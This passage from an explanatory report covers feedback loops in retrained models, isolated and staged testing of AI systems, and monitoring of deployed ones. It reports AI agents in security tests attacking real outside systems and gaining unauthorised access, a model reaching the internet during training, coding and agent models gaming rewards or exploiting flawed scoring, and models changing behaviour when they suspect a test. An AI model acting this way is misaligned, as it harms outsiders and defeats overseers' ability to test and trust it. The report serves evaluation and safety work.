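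Colacci and colleagues found that, before retraining, it may help to remove flagged patients who had no bad outcome, because the alert might have saved them. In the invented ward, however, this would remove the 90 patients who stayed well and keep the 10 who deteriorated. A model trained on those 10 alone would estimate the risk at 100%. Including older data and similar patients who received no alert would reduce this error, but the rule would still push estimates upwards.

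A more thorough solution is to predict the outcome separately for each possible treatment. For the patients in the invented ward, the model would predict a 40% risk without treatment and 10% with it. The outcomes of treated patients would then update only the second figure, so the alerts would continue. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach but warn that it ideally needs data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers must assume they have measured everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

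We can't tell from accuracy alone which loop is at work. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after release while harming patients, and that if it gets worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign that it is helping them. The bias therefore affects monitoring as well as training, as Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*.

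### Learning from users' reactions

Some systems learn directly from how people respond to them, which can be dangerous. An early example was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016 that was meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within a day users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and the company took it offline.

Companies now use users' reactions in more controlled ways, though OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, showed that approval can still be a poor guide. Cursor's coding model, Composer, has one of the fastest retraining cycles. In each five-hour round, the team collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model to earn more reward. If tests then show no significant decline, the team releases the new version. Jackson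 and colleagues keep the rounds short so that each version learns from its own behaviour, because training on an older version's data would make it easier to strengthen a habit past the point where it helps.

This training made edits last longer and users complain less, and it cut waiting time by 10.3% in the live comparison. The gains in edits and complaints are real, but they are close to what the training rewarded. An edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has noticed the bug in it.

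Composer learned to issue malformed commands because the team discarded those examples, which in effect gave them a reward of 0. Suppose a successful task earns 1 and a failed one −1 (the real rewards are more complicated). If the chance of success is p, the average reward for trying is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On those tasks, issuing a malformed command earned a higher average reward than trying. As with unpatrolled districts, the data lacked the cases that would have corrected the model. The team fixed this by keeping the malformed commands and counting them as failures.

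The habit of asking questions instead of editing was harder to fix, because a question is sometimes the right response. The reward did not penalize further questions, so the share of replies with edits would have kept falling steeply. The team was monitoring that share and changed the reward until the share levelled off. They don't explain how they found the malformed commands. Both problems came from a gap in the reward rule, and a higher average reward would not have revealed either.

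Missing data also affects Cursor's Tab model. After training on users' reactions, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher proportion of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the improvement came from showing fewer bad ones. But a suggestion that Tab withholds produces no reaction, so the team can't learn whether withholding it was right. The training method reduces this problem by making the model's choices partly random, so that it sometimes shows a suggestion it would usually withhold, much as a police force might send a few patrols to the quieter district.

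Feedback may become scarcer as coding models take on longer tasks. Users now typically respond to one of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for hours between replies and so get fewer reactions to learn from, though each reaction will be to a finished piece of work.

### When retraining settles, and where

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave such loops a common mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for the numbers that make up the model, and D(θ) for the cases and outcomes that arise while that model is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. Retraining then follows the rule

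θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

The developers collect data while version t is in use, then choose the model with the lowest average error on those data as the next version. A model is at a stable point if this procedure returns the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities. The first, ε, is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The second, γ, is how sharply the average error curves upwards around the best model. The third, β, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

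ε < γ/β

Each round then reduces the remaining distance to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If that ratio is 0.5, five rounds leave about 3% of the original distance. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a low prediction always leads to a high outcome and a high prediction to a low one, so retraining alternates between the two forever. The invented ward behaves the same way, because a tiny change in a prediction near the 20% cut-off can switch treatment on or off.

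A stable model can still be unfair. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this kind of loop with a biased coin, but the same equations can describe a hypothetical lender. Without the lender's influence, 70% of borrowers in one group would pay late and 30% in another. The lender charges people more if their predicted risk is above 50% and less if it is below. This pushes the real rate of late payment further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. For the first group, a prediction of 70% leads to a real rate of 74%. Retraining on that rate raises it to 74.8%, and with further retraining it settles at 75%.

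| Model | Predicted for first group | Observed in first group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error once in use | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

By symmetry, the second group settles at 25%. The stable model has an O:E ratio of 1 in both groups, so an audit of calibration would find no unfairness. Yet the lender's prices have widened the gap between the groups' late-payment rates from 40 percentage points to 50. The model with the lowest error would not help borrowers either. It overstates the first group's risk, which pushes more of those borrowers into late payment and makes the outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and lowest-error models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model, but their guarantee covers only prediction error.

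Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examines what happens when the model's influence is strong. Consider a video site that promotes videos with a high predicted watch time, which makes people watch them for longer. Let s be the watch time due to the video's quality, and b the strength of the site's influence. Developers can also add a penalty δ that discourages large predictions, a technique called regularisation. Then

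next prediction = (s + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

With b = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.75, so the predictions settle. For any positive b, they settle if δ is greater than b − 1. Predictions can therefore settle even under strong feedback, provided that some part of the outcome is independent of the model.

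Similar cases can still get different predictions at the stable point. Suppose two videos are equally good, with s = 10 minutes, but the site's influence is 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes and 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 minutes. With δ = 1, they settle at 6.7 and 8.3 minutes. The penalty removes most of the distortion, but people actually watch for 13.3 and 16.7 minutes, so each prediction is half the actual watch time. Developers who use the penalty must correct the predictions before using them as estimates.

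Hardt also shows how to separate quality from influence by comparing three successive versions. Without a penalty, the second video's predictions might be 10, 18 and 24.4 minutes. The ratio of the increases, 6.4 to 8, gives b = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × 10 from 18 then gives s = 10, the video's quality. Developers can use this method before retraining settles, but they need accurate averages, and both s and b must stay constant from one version to the next. If viewers' tastes change in the meantime, the ratio reflects both drift and feedback, and developers can't tell from the versions alone how much of the change the site caused.

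## Testing a system cut off from outside inputs

A feedback loop needs contact with the outside world, so an obvious precaution is to test a system before it has any. In an isolated test, the system works on stored cases instead of live inputs, and its outputs don't reach any patient, borrower or website. Isolation protects people outside the test and makes the test repeatable. Testers can give two versions of a model the same cases and attribute any difference in the results to the versions, apart from differences caused by the randomness in many models' answers.

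Isolating a learning system also removes the inputs that will shape it. Testers can therefore evaluate only the present model, because the data that will produce the next one don't exist yet. They can run the update rule on stored data, but this shows only how the system would develop if future data were similar. The people responsible for the system want evidence that it is safe before they expose anyone to it, but part of that evidence can come only from exposing people to it.

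Suppose staff at the invented hospital test their model every month on stored records from the first month. Because those records never change, the O:E ratio could stay at 1.0 for each group even after readmissions had risen in both.

### What isolation prevents

Tests of AI systems with internet access have already harmed outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, they acted against real people and systems that had nothing to do with the task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began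 monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

A test can also be less isolated than the testers believe, so they have to check the isolation as well as the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In these tests, which an outside partner had built, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was among some transcripts that this search missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing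 else as serious.

OpenAI's isolation of a research model failed on 20 September 2026, when the model gained limited internet access during a training run that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company announced later that month that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI's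 *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms the change and adds that the company's strongest models continually test the containment.

There is especially good reason to isolate a model during training, because it keeps changing and nobody has yet tested the version that is running. But when a stored copy of the web replaces the live one, pages don't change in response to the model's actions and nobody answers its messages. The model first uses live websites after training, so some of the risk moves to that stage.

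### Five ways to test

Testers can choose how much of the outside world to let in.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses | Whom it can harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | How the present model handles chosen cases, including rare ones | Later versions, and cases nobody thought of | Nobody outside, if the isolation holds |
| Replay of logged data | How a new version handles real past cases | People's reactions to the new version, and recent changes | People in the logs, if their data leak |
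| Simulated users | Many rounds of use and updating | Whatever the simulation gets wrong | Nobody outside, if the isolation holds |
| Shadow mode | How the system handles today's cases | The effects of acting on its outputs | People whose live data it receives, if those data leak |
| Limited release | Real reactions and outcomes | Rare failures, slow effects, and effects of scale | The people included |

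Testers freeze a copy of the model by switching off learning, then run it on a fixed set of cases. This is the best way to look for a known danger that would seldom arise in ordinary use. However, somebody has to think of the danger first, and OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for flattery. The company now describes such tests as a measure of known risks, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) pairs them with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers try to provoke failures.

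Simulated users let testers run the update rule for many rounds without risk to anyone. Cursor learns from real users because simulated ones introduce modelling error, and even a modest error can reverse a result. In the invented ward of the previous section, retraining turns the alerts off if doctors act on more than two-thirds of them. If the simulated doctors act on 60% of alerts and real doctors act on 80%, the problem will not appear in the simulation. Testers should therefore run the simulation over the whole range of plausible behaviour and note where the result changes.

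In shadow mode, the system receives live inputs and staff record its outputs without acting on them. At the invented hospital, this would reveal the O:E ratio of 2.0 in group B once the outcomes came in. It would also expose faults in the live data, such as a change in how the hospital counts emergency visits. But, like any silent trial, it can't reveal a feedback loop. If the system learns while in shadow mode, it learns from outcomes that the old system helped to produce. Agents are even harder to test this way, because if testers block an email that an agent tries to send, they never see the reply or what the agent would have done next.

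A limited release fills these gaps by letting some people use the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited number of its own staff. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests, which it could not have written before the release because nobody knew what to test for. It also improved the training and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

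Early users may not be typical, and a small release can understate the feedback between a model and the data it learns from. If 1% of users get the new model and it learns from everyone's data, 99% of that data still reflects the old model. A feedback loop too weak to notice at that scale may become strong when everyone has the new model.

### Replaying old cases

Replay can work in two ways, depending on whether testers can judge an output without knowing what happened next. With a chatbot they often can, so they take logged conversations, remove the last answer from each, have the new model write its own, and count the bad answers. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares forecasts made this way with the rates of bad behaviour that followed in real use. For kinds of behaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay gave a better forecast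 than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 comparisons. It beat a test made of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 comparisons. These numbers are small, and chance alone would produce 8 or more wins out of 11 about one time in nine if each method were equally likely to win.

Replay also covers only what is in the logs. OpenAI says replay represents risks above a certain frequency in current traffic, whereas a purpose-built test can target much rarer ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. The age of the logs matters too. In another trial, OpenAI had five of its models write new final answers for about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The researchers used an automatic judge to check for 19 kinds of bad behaviour and compared the results with rates in real use. They warned that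 people now use AI differently, so older conversations may not bring out the same failures.

Other systems choose an action whose value depends on what happens afterwards. The log contains the outcome of the action that the old system chose, and nobody knows what the alternative would have led to. If the old system chose partly at random, testers can still estimate how the new one would have done, using a method called inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the chance that the old system would choose a given action. For each record i, let xᵢ be the case, aᵢ the action taken and rᵢ the outcome. With n records,

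estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × p_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where p_old and p_new are the chances that the old and new systems would choose that action in that case. The division corrects for how often the old system chose each action. An action that it chose rarely is scarce in the log, so each record of it gets a larger weight.

Suppose the invented hospital's old system has a nurse phone a random 10% of patients after discharge, and a new system would have the nurse phone everyone. Only about 100 of 1,000 records are usable. Each of these has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the other 900 have a weight of zero because the new system would have phoned those patients. If 7 of the 100 patients were readmitted, the estimated readmission rate under the new system is 7 × 10/1,000 = 7%. The 95% margin of error is about ±5 percentage points, so the hospital can't tell whether phoning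 everyone would improve on its usual readmission rate of 10%. If the new system had handled all 1,000 patients, the margin would have been about ±1.6 points.

A month of 10,000 discharges would provide about 1,000 usable records, only about 100 of them from group B. The share of usable records shrinks quickly when a system makes several choices in a row. If the old system had a 10% chance of making each of three choices that the new one always makes, about one record in 1,000 is usable, and each usable record has a weight of 1,000.

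The method also needs accurate propensities. If nurses phoned patients who looked frail and didn't record why, the weights would be wrong, and the calls would seem less effective than they were. If the old system never phoned anyone, reweighting could not supply the missing outcomes. Even with perfect weights, the estimate applies only to the period the log covers, so it would not reflect a later doubling of readmissions in group B.

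### What a clean result allows

A test with no failures at all still leaves room for many in use. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the system is used a million times a day, that limit allows about 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

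The limit is looser for small groups. If the 3,000 trials have the same mix of patients as the invented hospital, only 300 involve group B. With no failures among those 300, the failure rate for group B could still be as high as 1%, ten times the overall limit.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the test leaves out a kind of use that makes up 1% of real uses, and the system fails in half of those cases. The test could run forever without a failure, while a million real uses a day would produce 5,000 failures a day. Running more trials of the same kinds of use wouldn't fix this. For a learning system, the limit also applies only to the version tested.

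### When a model recognises a test

Models can notice differences between test cases and real ones. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers who read it often find remarks about being in a test. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

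The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how often it concluded that it was in one or acted differently as a result. To judge whether the model can tell tests from real use, one also needs to know how often it raises the possibility when people are really using it. If that rate were also 96%, raising the possibility would not indicate whether the model was being tested.

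*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compares how often OpenAI's models suspected they were being tested during tests and during real use. The rate was higher in traditional tests than in real use, but similar when the tests replayed real conversations. This is a good reason to build tests from real conversations where possible. However, a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the lack of such a statement is weak evidence that it didn't.

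The safety concern is whether, and by how much, a model changes its behaviour when it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. As cheema points out, the company gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

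OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents on long tasks in which they had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, which is surprising because one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

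They then varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct aim of the test changed its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong aim changed the rate in the other. For example, an agent that believes a test is about persistence might push past a warning it would otherwise respect. The experiment shows that beliefs about the aim can change behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they account for the whole gap, which also depends on how closely the real situations matched the tests.

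The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) got a different result in a small experiment on Anthropic's models, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The experiment added one line to the start of a task that tempts a model to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line mentions behaviour and so hints at the aim. A low rate of cheating in an obvious test may not carry over to other tasks. Fable 5.2 still exploited a flawed scoring method on an ordinary programming task.

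A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In the AISI incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were part of the test. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

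That advice is sound, because a model that excuses harm by claiming that nothing is real may make the same mistake in real use. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised the test. But Hsu and Arnesen's result means testers can't assume the true failure rate is always higher than the measured one. They have to measure the gap by running the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the results with real use. OpenAI has begun to track this gap.

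### Widening exposure in stages

None of the five tests can replace the others, so the practical question is how quickly to move from isolation to full use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favours staged release, live data on how the system behaves, and permission that the developer must renew. A team could apply that idea in this order:

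1. Check the isolation, then run a frozen copy on every known kind of failure.
2. Replay recent logs, and run the update rule with simulated users under a range of assumptions.
3. Use shadow mode until the outcomes are known. At the invented hospital that means at least a month if readmissions count for 30 days.
4. Release the model to a limited number of people with learning switched off.
5. Switch learning on for those people, and give the system to more of them only if its later versions also hold up.

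Releasing the model before switching on learning makes failures easier to trace, because the update rule can't have caused any that appear while the model is still frozen.

The limit on clean trials also suggests how large each release should be. Let n be the number of uses so far without a failure, and H the largest number of failures that the team would accept in the next release. The failure rate could be as high as 3/n, so the next release should have at most

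N = H × n/3 uses.

Suppose that H is 10 and that the model has passed 3,000 isolated trials. The first release can then have 10,000 uses. After that, the team should count only real uses, because the isolated trials may not resemble them. If none of the 10,000 uses fails, the next release can have about 33,000 uses, and the one after that about 144,000. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. The team should start a new count for each new version of the model.

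The team should apply the rule to each group separately and widen only once every group has met it. At the invented hospital, group A reaches 3,000 discharges in ten days, while group B takes three months. An unforeseen kind of failure should stop the widening whatever the count, as it did with OpenAI's model for long tasks, until the team has built a test for it and the system has passed.

For the worst failures, the formula allows almost no increase in use. If the team accepts at most a 1% chance of a single failure, H is 0.01, and 3,000 clean trials justify only 10 uses. Counting successes can't show that such a system is safe enough for a million uses a day. Before letting more people use the system, the team has to limit the harm that a failure could do, for example by withholding internet access or requiring a person to approve each action.

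## Choosing what to monitor

Once people are using a system, its team has to decide which measurements would reveal problems and how much each can change before someone investigates. Harm to people is the strongest evidence of a problem, but it usually appears last. Earlier signs leave more time to act but are harder to interpret, so the team needs to monitor both.

There is little agreed guidance on how to choose what to monitor. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drawing on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale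 effects on society. The paper collects problems and opinions but tests no methods, so it is better evidence of what practitioners lack than of which methods work.

### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | Example in the invented hospital | When staff know it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Ages, diagnoses, emergency visits | At once | Changes in what the inputs mean |
| Outputs | Predicted risks | At once | Errors that leave the scores unchanged |
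| Outcomes | Readmissions within 30 days | After a month | Patients who go to another hospital |
| Human responses | How often nurses override a score | Within hours or days | Mistakes that people trust |
| Harm | Injuries and complaints | Often months later | Harm that nobody connects to the system |

Changes in inputs are easy to detect, but they are a poor indicator of whether anything is wrong. In a review of 94 monitoring studies, Leest and colleagues warn that inputs can shift harmlessly and that a model can fail without a detectable shift. The marketing campaign in their website example changed the inputs without making the predictions worse. In the invented hospital, the predictions could get worse while the inputs stay the same. If a clinic that cares for group B closes, those patients' records look the same on the day of discharge, but twice as many of the patients come back.

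Input checks are most useful for finding faults, such as missing values or a field that has stopped updating, because staff can start repairs the same day. To interpret subtler changes, staff need to know what else has changed. Leest and colleagues describe engineers who set rules, such as sending an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and often record the reason only in chat messages or private notes. Badly chosen thresholds produce so many alerts that people start to ignore them. A dated log of software changes, clinic closures and new medical guidelines, kept beside the charts, would help staff tell a fault from a harmless change.

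Outputs are just as quick to check and just as ambiguous. The pneumonia classifier described earlier flags 14% of X-rays in summer and 18% in winter. This rise is appropriate because more patients are ill in winter. In the invented hospital, the scores stay at 10% while readmissions in group B double, so a chart of the scores would not show the increase.

Users may notice a system's failure before any monitor does, as Davis and colleagues point out in their 2022 study of models at Vanderbilt. But their overrides are hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that the model has improved or that nurses have stopped checking it. Surveys have their own bias. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people ignore them or answer only when unhappy. Human interaction made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so researchers may have neglected it.

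Reports of harm can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* asks British hospitals to report concerns to the developer and to the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme. Such reports work best for striking single events. Group B's 100 additional readmissions a month would probably prompt no reports, because each one would look like an ordinary case of a patient getting worse.

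### Baselines and tolerances

A baseline is the value of a measure when the team judged the system acceptable, and a tolerance is the largest departure from that value the team will accept without a review. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established baselines and called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Rao and colleagues list both as gaps and give no figures.

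The baseline should come from live data where possible. Davis and colleagues note that a model's performance may change when it moves from research records to a working hospital, because some data arrive later or in a different form. Shadow mode can supply live figures before release. The team should keep comparing new results with that first baseline. If it compares each month only with the previous one, a rise of 0.2 percentage points a month will never exceed a two-point tolerance, even though the total passes two points within a year.

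A baseline can also include an existing bias. The surgical models at the veterans' hospitals predicted a smaller share of women's readmissions than men's from the beginning, and a monitor that tracked only change would not have flagged that gap. A team therefore needs limits on both the size of the gap and how much it changes.

The right fairness measure depends on what people do with the output.

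| Use | Error that does the damage | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses phone patients above a risk cut-off | Underestimated risk | O:E ratio for patients near the cut-off |
| Doctors treat patients whom the system flags | A flag that is less reliable for one group | Share of flagged patients who are ill |
| Doctors send home everyone the system clears | Missed illness | Share of ill patients flagged |
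| Staff interview every flagged patient | Wasted interviews | Interviews needed to find one true case |

Whether a change in calibration is good or bad can depend on how the score is used. Davis and colleagues followed LACE+, a readmission score, at Vanderbilt from January 2018 to March 2022. Its O:E ratio showed no significant trend for two and a half years, then may have declined in the last year. LACE+ was a benchmark for the quality of care, so a falling ratio could mean that the hospital was preventing readmissions, and recalibrating the score would have removed the sign of that improvement. If doctors had been using the score to decide who needed help, the same fall would have meant that it overstated patients' risk.

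Suppose the invented hospital uses the score to guide follow-up calls, and staff decide that a rise from 10% to 12% in either group would matter, which is an O:E ratio of 1.2. They can choose this figure without statistics, but how soon they can detect such a rise depends on the number of patients.

### How many cases each group needs

The standard error is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true rate when only chance separates them. For a true rate p and n cases it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.3/√n when p is 10%. Analysts often treat a change of three standard errors as too large to blame on chance. A two-point rise reaches that size when

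3 × 0.3/√n = 0.02, so √n = 45 and n = 2,025.

Group A supplies 2,025 discharges in a week, and group B takes two months. Staff must then wait another 30 days for the last readmissions. The same formula gives the time for other changes.

| Rise from 10% to | Cases needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 8,100 | 27 days | 8 months |
| 12% | 2,025 | 1 week | 2 months |
| 20% | 81 | Under a day | 2 to 3 days |

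The last row is approximate because the formula is imprecise for so few cases, but it shows that anyone who looked at group B separately would quickly notice its doubling. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Even 2,025 cases give only about an even chance of detecting a true rise to 12%, because random variation puts half of such samples below the detection threshold. For a 90% chance, staff need about 4,300 cases, which is more than four months of group B.

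Applying the same monthly limit to every group would cause frequent false alarms in the smaller ones. If staff investigated whenever a group's O:E ratio left the range 0.9 to 1.1, chance alone would trigger a review of group A about once in 50 years and of group B in about three months out of ten. Staff could prevent most of these false alarms by widening group B's range to three standard errors, which is 0.72 to 1.28. But group B's readmission rate could then reach nearly 13% without a review, while group A's could not pass 11%, so group B would get less protection because it is smaller. A fairer policy is to keep the two-point tolerance for both groups and find more data for group B.

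The baseline may need more data too. In the hospital example it is exact, because it is the model's own prediction. For other measures, such as the share of scans that a system misreads, the team has to estimate the baseline from earlier cases. If that share is 10% and the estimate for group B uses 1,000 scans, its standard error is 0.95 points. A two-point change would then be less than three standard errors, however many scans the team collected later. With 4,050 scans in the baseline, the team would need another 4,050 afterwards for a two-point change to equal three standard errors. Feng and colleagues warn that collecting enough cases to set a threshold for each group may delay a release.

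There are three main ways to get more data for a small group:

- **A longer window.** This is the simplest remedy, but it delays the answer and blurs recent changes. A two-point rise that starts halfway through a two-month window appears as a rise of one point.
- **Pooling.** Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor models together through the networks that already exchange health records. Five hospitals like the invented one would collect 2,025 cases from group B in 12 days. But if the rate rose to 12% at only one of them, the pooled rate would rise to just 10.4%, and detecting that would take about 50,600 cases, or ten months. Pooling suits changes that affect every hospital, such as a new form of a disease, and can hide a fault in one hospital's records.
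- **Extra labelling.** This helps when someone has to establish the right answer by hand. If radiologists can re-read 1,000 scans a month, a random sample with the hospital's mix contains 100 from group B, and reaching 2,025 takes 20 months. Re-reading 500 from each group takes four months. The team must then weight the groups 90 to 10 again when it calculates the overall rate.

Extra labelling can't increase the number of discharges, and the hospital already counts its own readmissions. But staff could phone patients in group B to find out who had been readmitted to another hospital. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their own figures miss these readmissions.

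### Outcomes that come late or only for some cases

Rao and colleagues identify a lack of ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with the outputs, as a major barrier. They cite research that describes such answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Evaluators of a system that writes text may have no reliable reference at all. This also makes drift hard to detect, and participants asked how to tell that a model has become stale.

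When outcomes are only late, the safest approach is to compare patients at the same stage. If staff count readmissions among people who left hospital only two weeks ago, the O:E ratio will be too low. They can instead compare readmissions in the first week after discharge with first-week readmissions in earlier months. If a month's discharges from group B normally lead to 100 readmissions, 40 of them in the first week, then 80 in that week would be a warning three weeks before the full count.

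Leest and colleagues also describe methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its inputs and predictions before any outcomes arrive. These can help when the mix of cases changes, but they can't be trusted when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as happens in group B.

Outcomes that are known for only some cases can be more misleading than outcomes that arrive late. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a system that used to flag 90 of them now flags 60. Doctors order a definitive test for every flagged patient and for 10% of the rest, so they find the 60 and about 4 of the 40 that the system missed. The system therefore appears to catch 60 of 64 cases, or 94%. Before the decline it would have appeared to catch 90 of 91, or 99%, so the measured detection rate falls by about 5 percentage points when the true rate has fallen by 30.

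If doctors choose the 10% at random, the hospital can correct the estimate by counting each missed case ten times. This gives the true figure, 60 out of 100. The correction fails if doctors test the patients who look most ill, unless the hospital knows how likely each patient was to get a test.

### When the system's advice alters the outcome

When staff act on correct warnings, as in the invented ward, the O:E ratio no longer measures the model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues worked out what to monitor instead for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment for five days later or discharges the patient without one. The model predicts the risk of readmission under each option. The hospital wants to know how accurate the predictions for each option would be if every patient had received it, but it sees each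 patient's outcome under only one option.

In an invented example, the model predicts that 100 patients will come back if they get no appointment. Of the 60 who are gravely ill, 80% would come back, as would half of the 40 who are less ill. The prediction is right for 48 + 20 = 68 of the 100. Clinicians book appointments for 50 of the gravely ill patients and 10 of the others. That leaves 10 gravely ill and 30 less ill patients without an appointment, of whom 8 + 15 = 23 come back, or 58%. The model looks worse than it is because clinicians gave most of the appointments to the patients about whom it was most often right.

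The weighting used to replay old cases corrects this. A gravely ill patient had a 1 in 6 chance of getting no appointment, so each one who got none counts six times. The others had a 3 in 4 chance, so each of them who got none counts 4/3 times. The estimate is 8 × 6 + 15 × 4/3 = 68. As in replay, the method fails if one kind of patient always gets the same option. Feng and colleagues note that this is more likely when the model is accurate.

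They propose three quantities to monitor. The simplest is average predictive value for each option: the share of patients predicted to come back who would do so, and the share predicted to stay well who would do so. A stricter check applies the same test within each group the team has named in advance. The strictest tests for over-confident risk predictions in any group. A predicted risk below 50% must not understate the true risk by more than a set margin, and one above 50% must not overstate it by more than that margin. With a margin of two percentage points, the invented hospital's 10% prediction would fail for group B, whose true risk is 20%. It would pass if the true risk were 5%, so this check does not catch every error in calibration.

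| Quantity | If the hospital assigns appointments at random | If it uses ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
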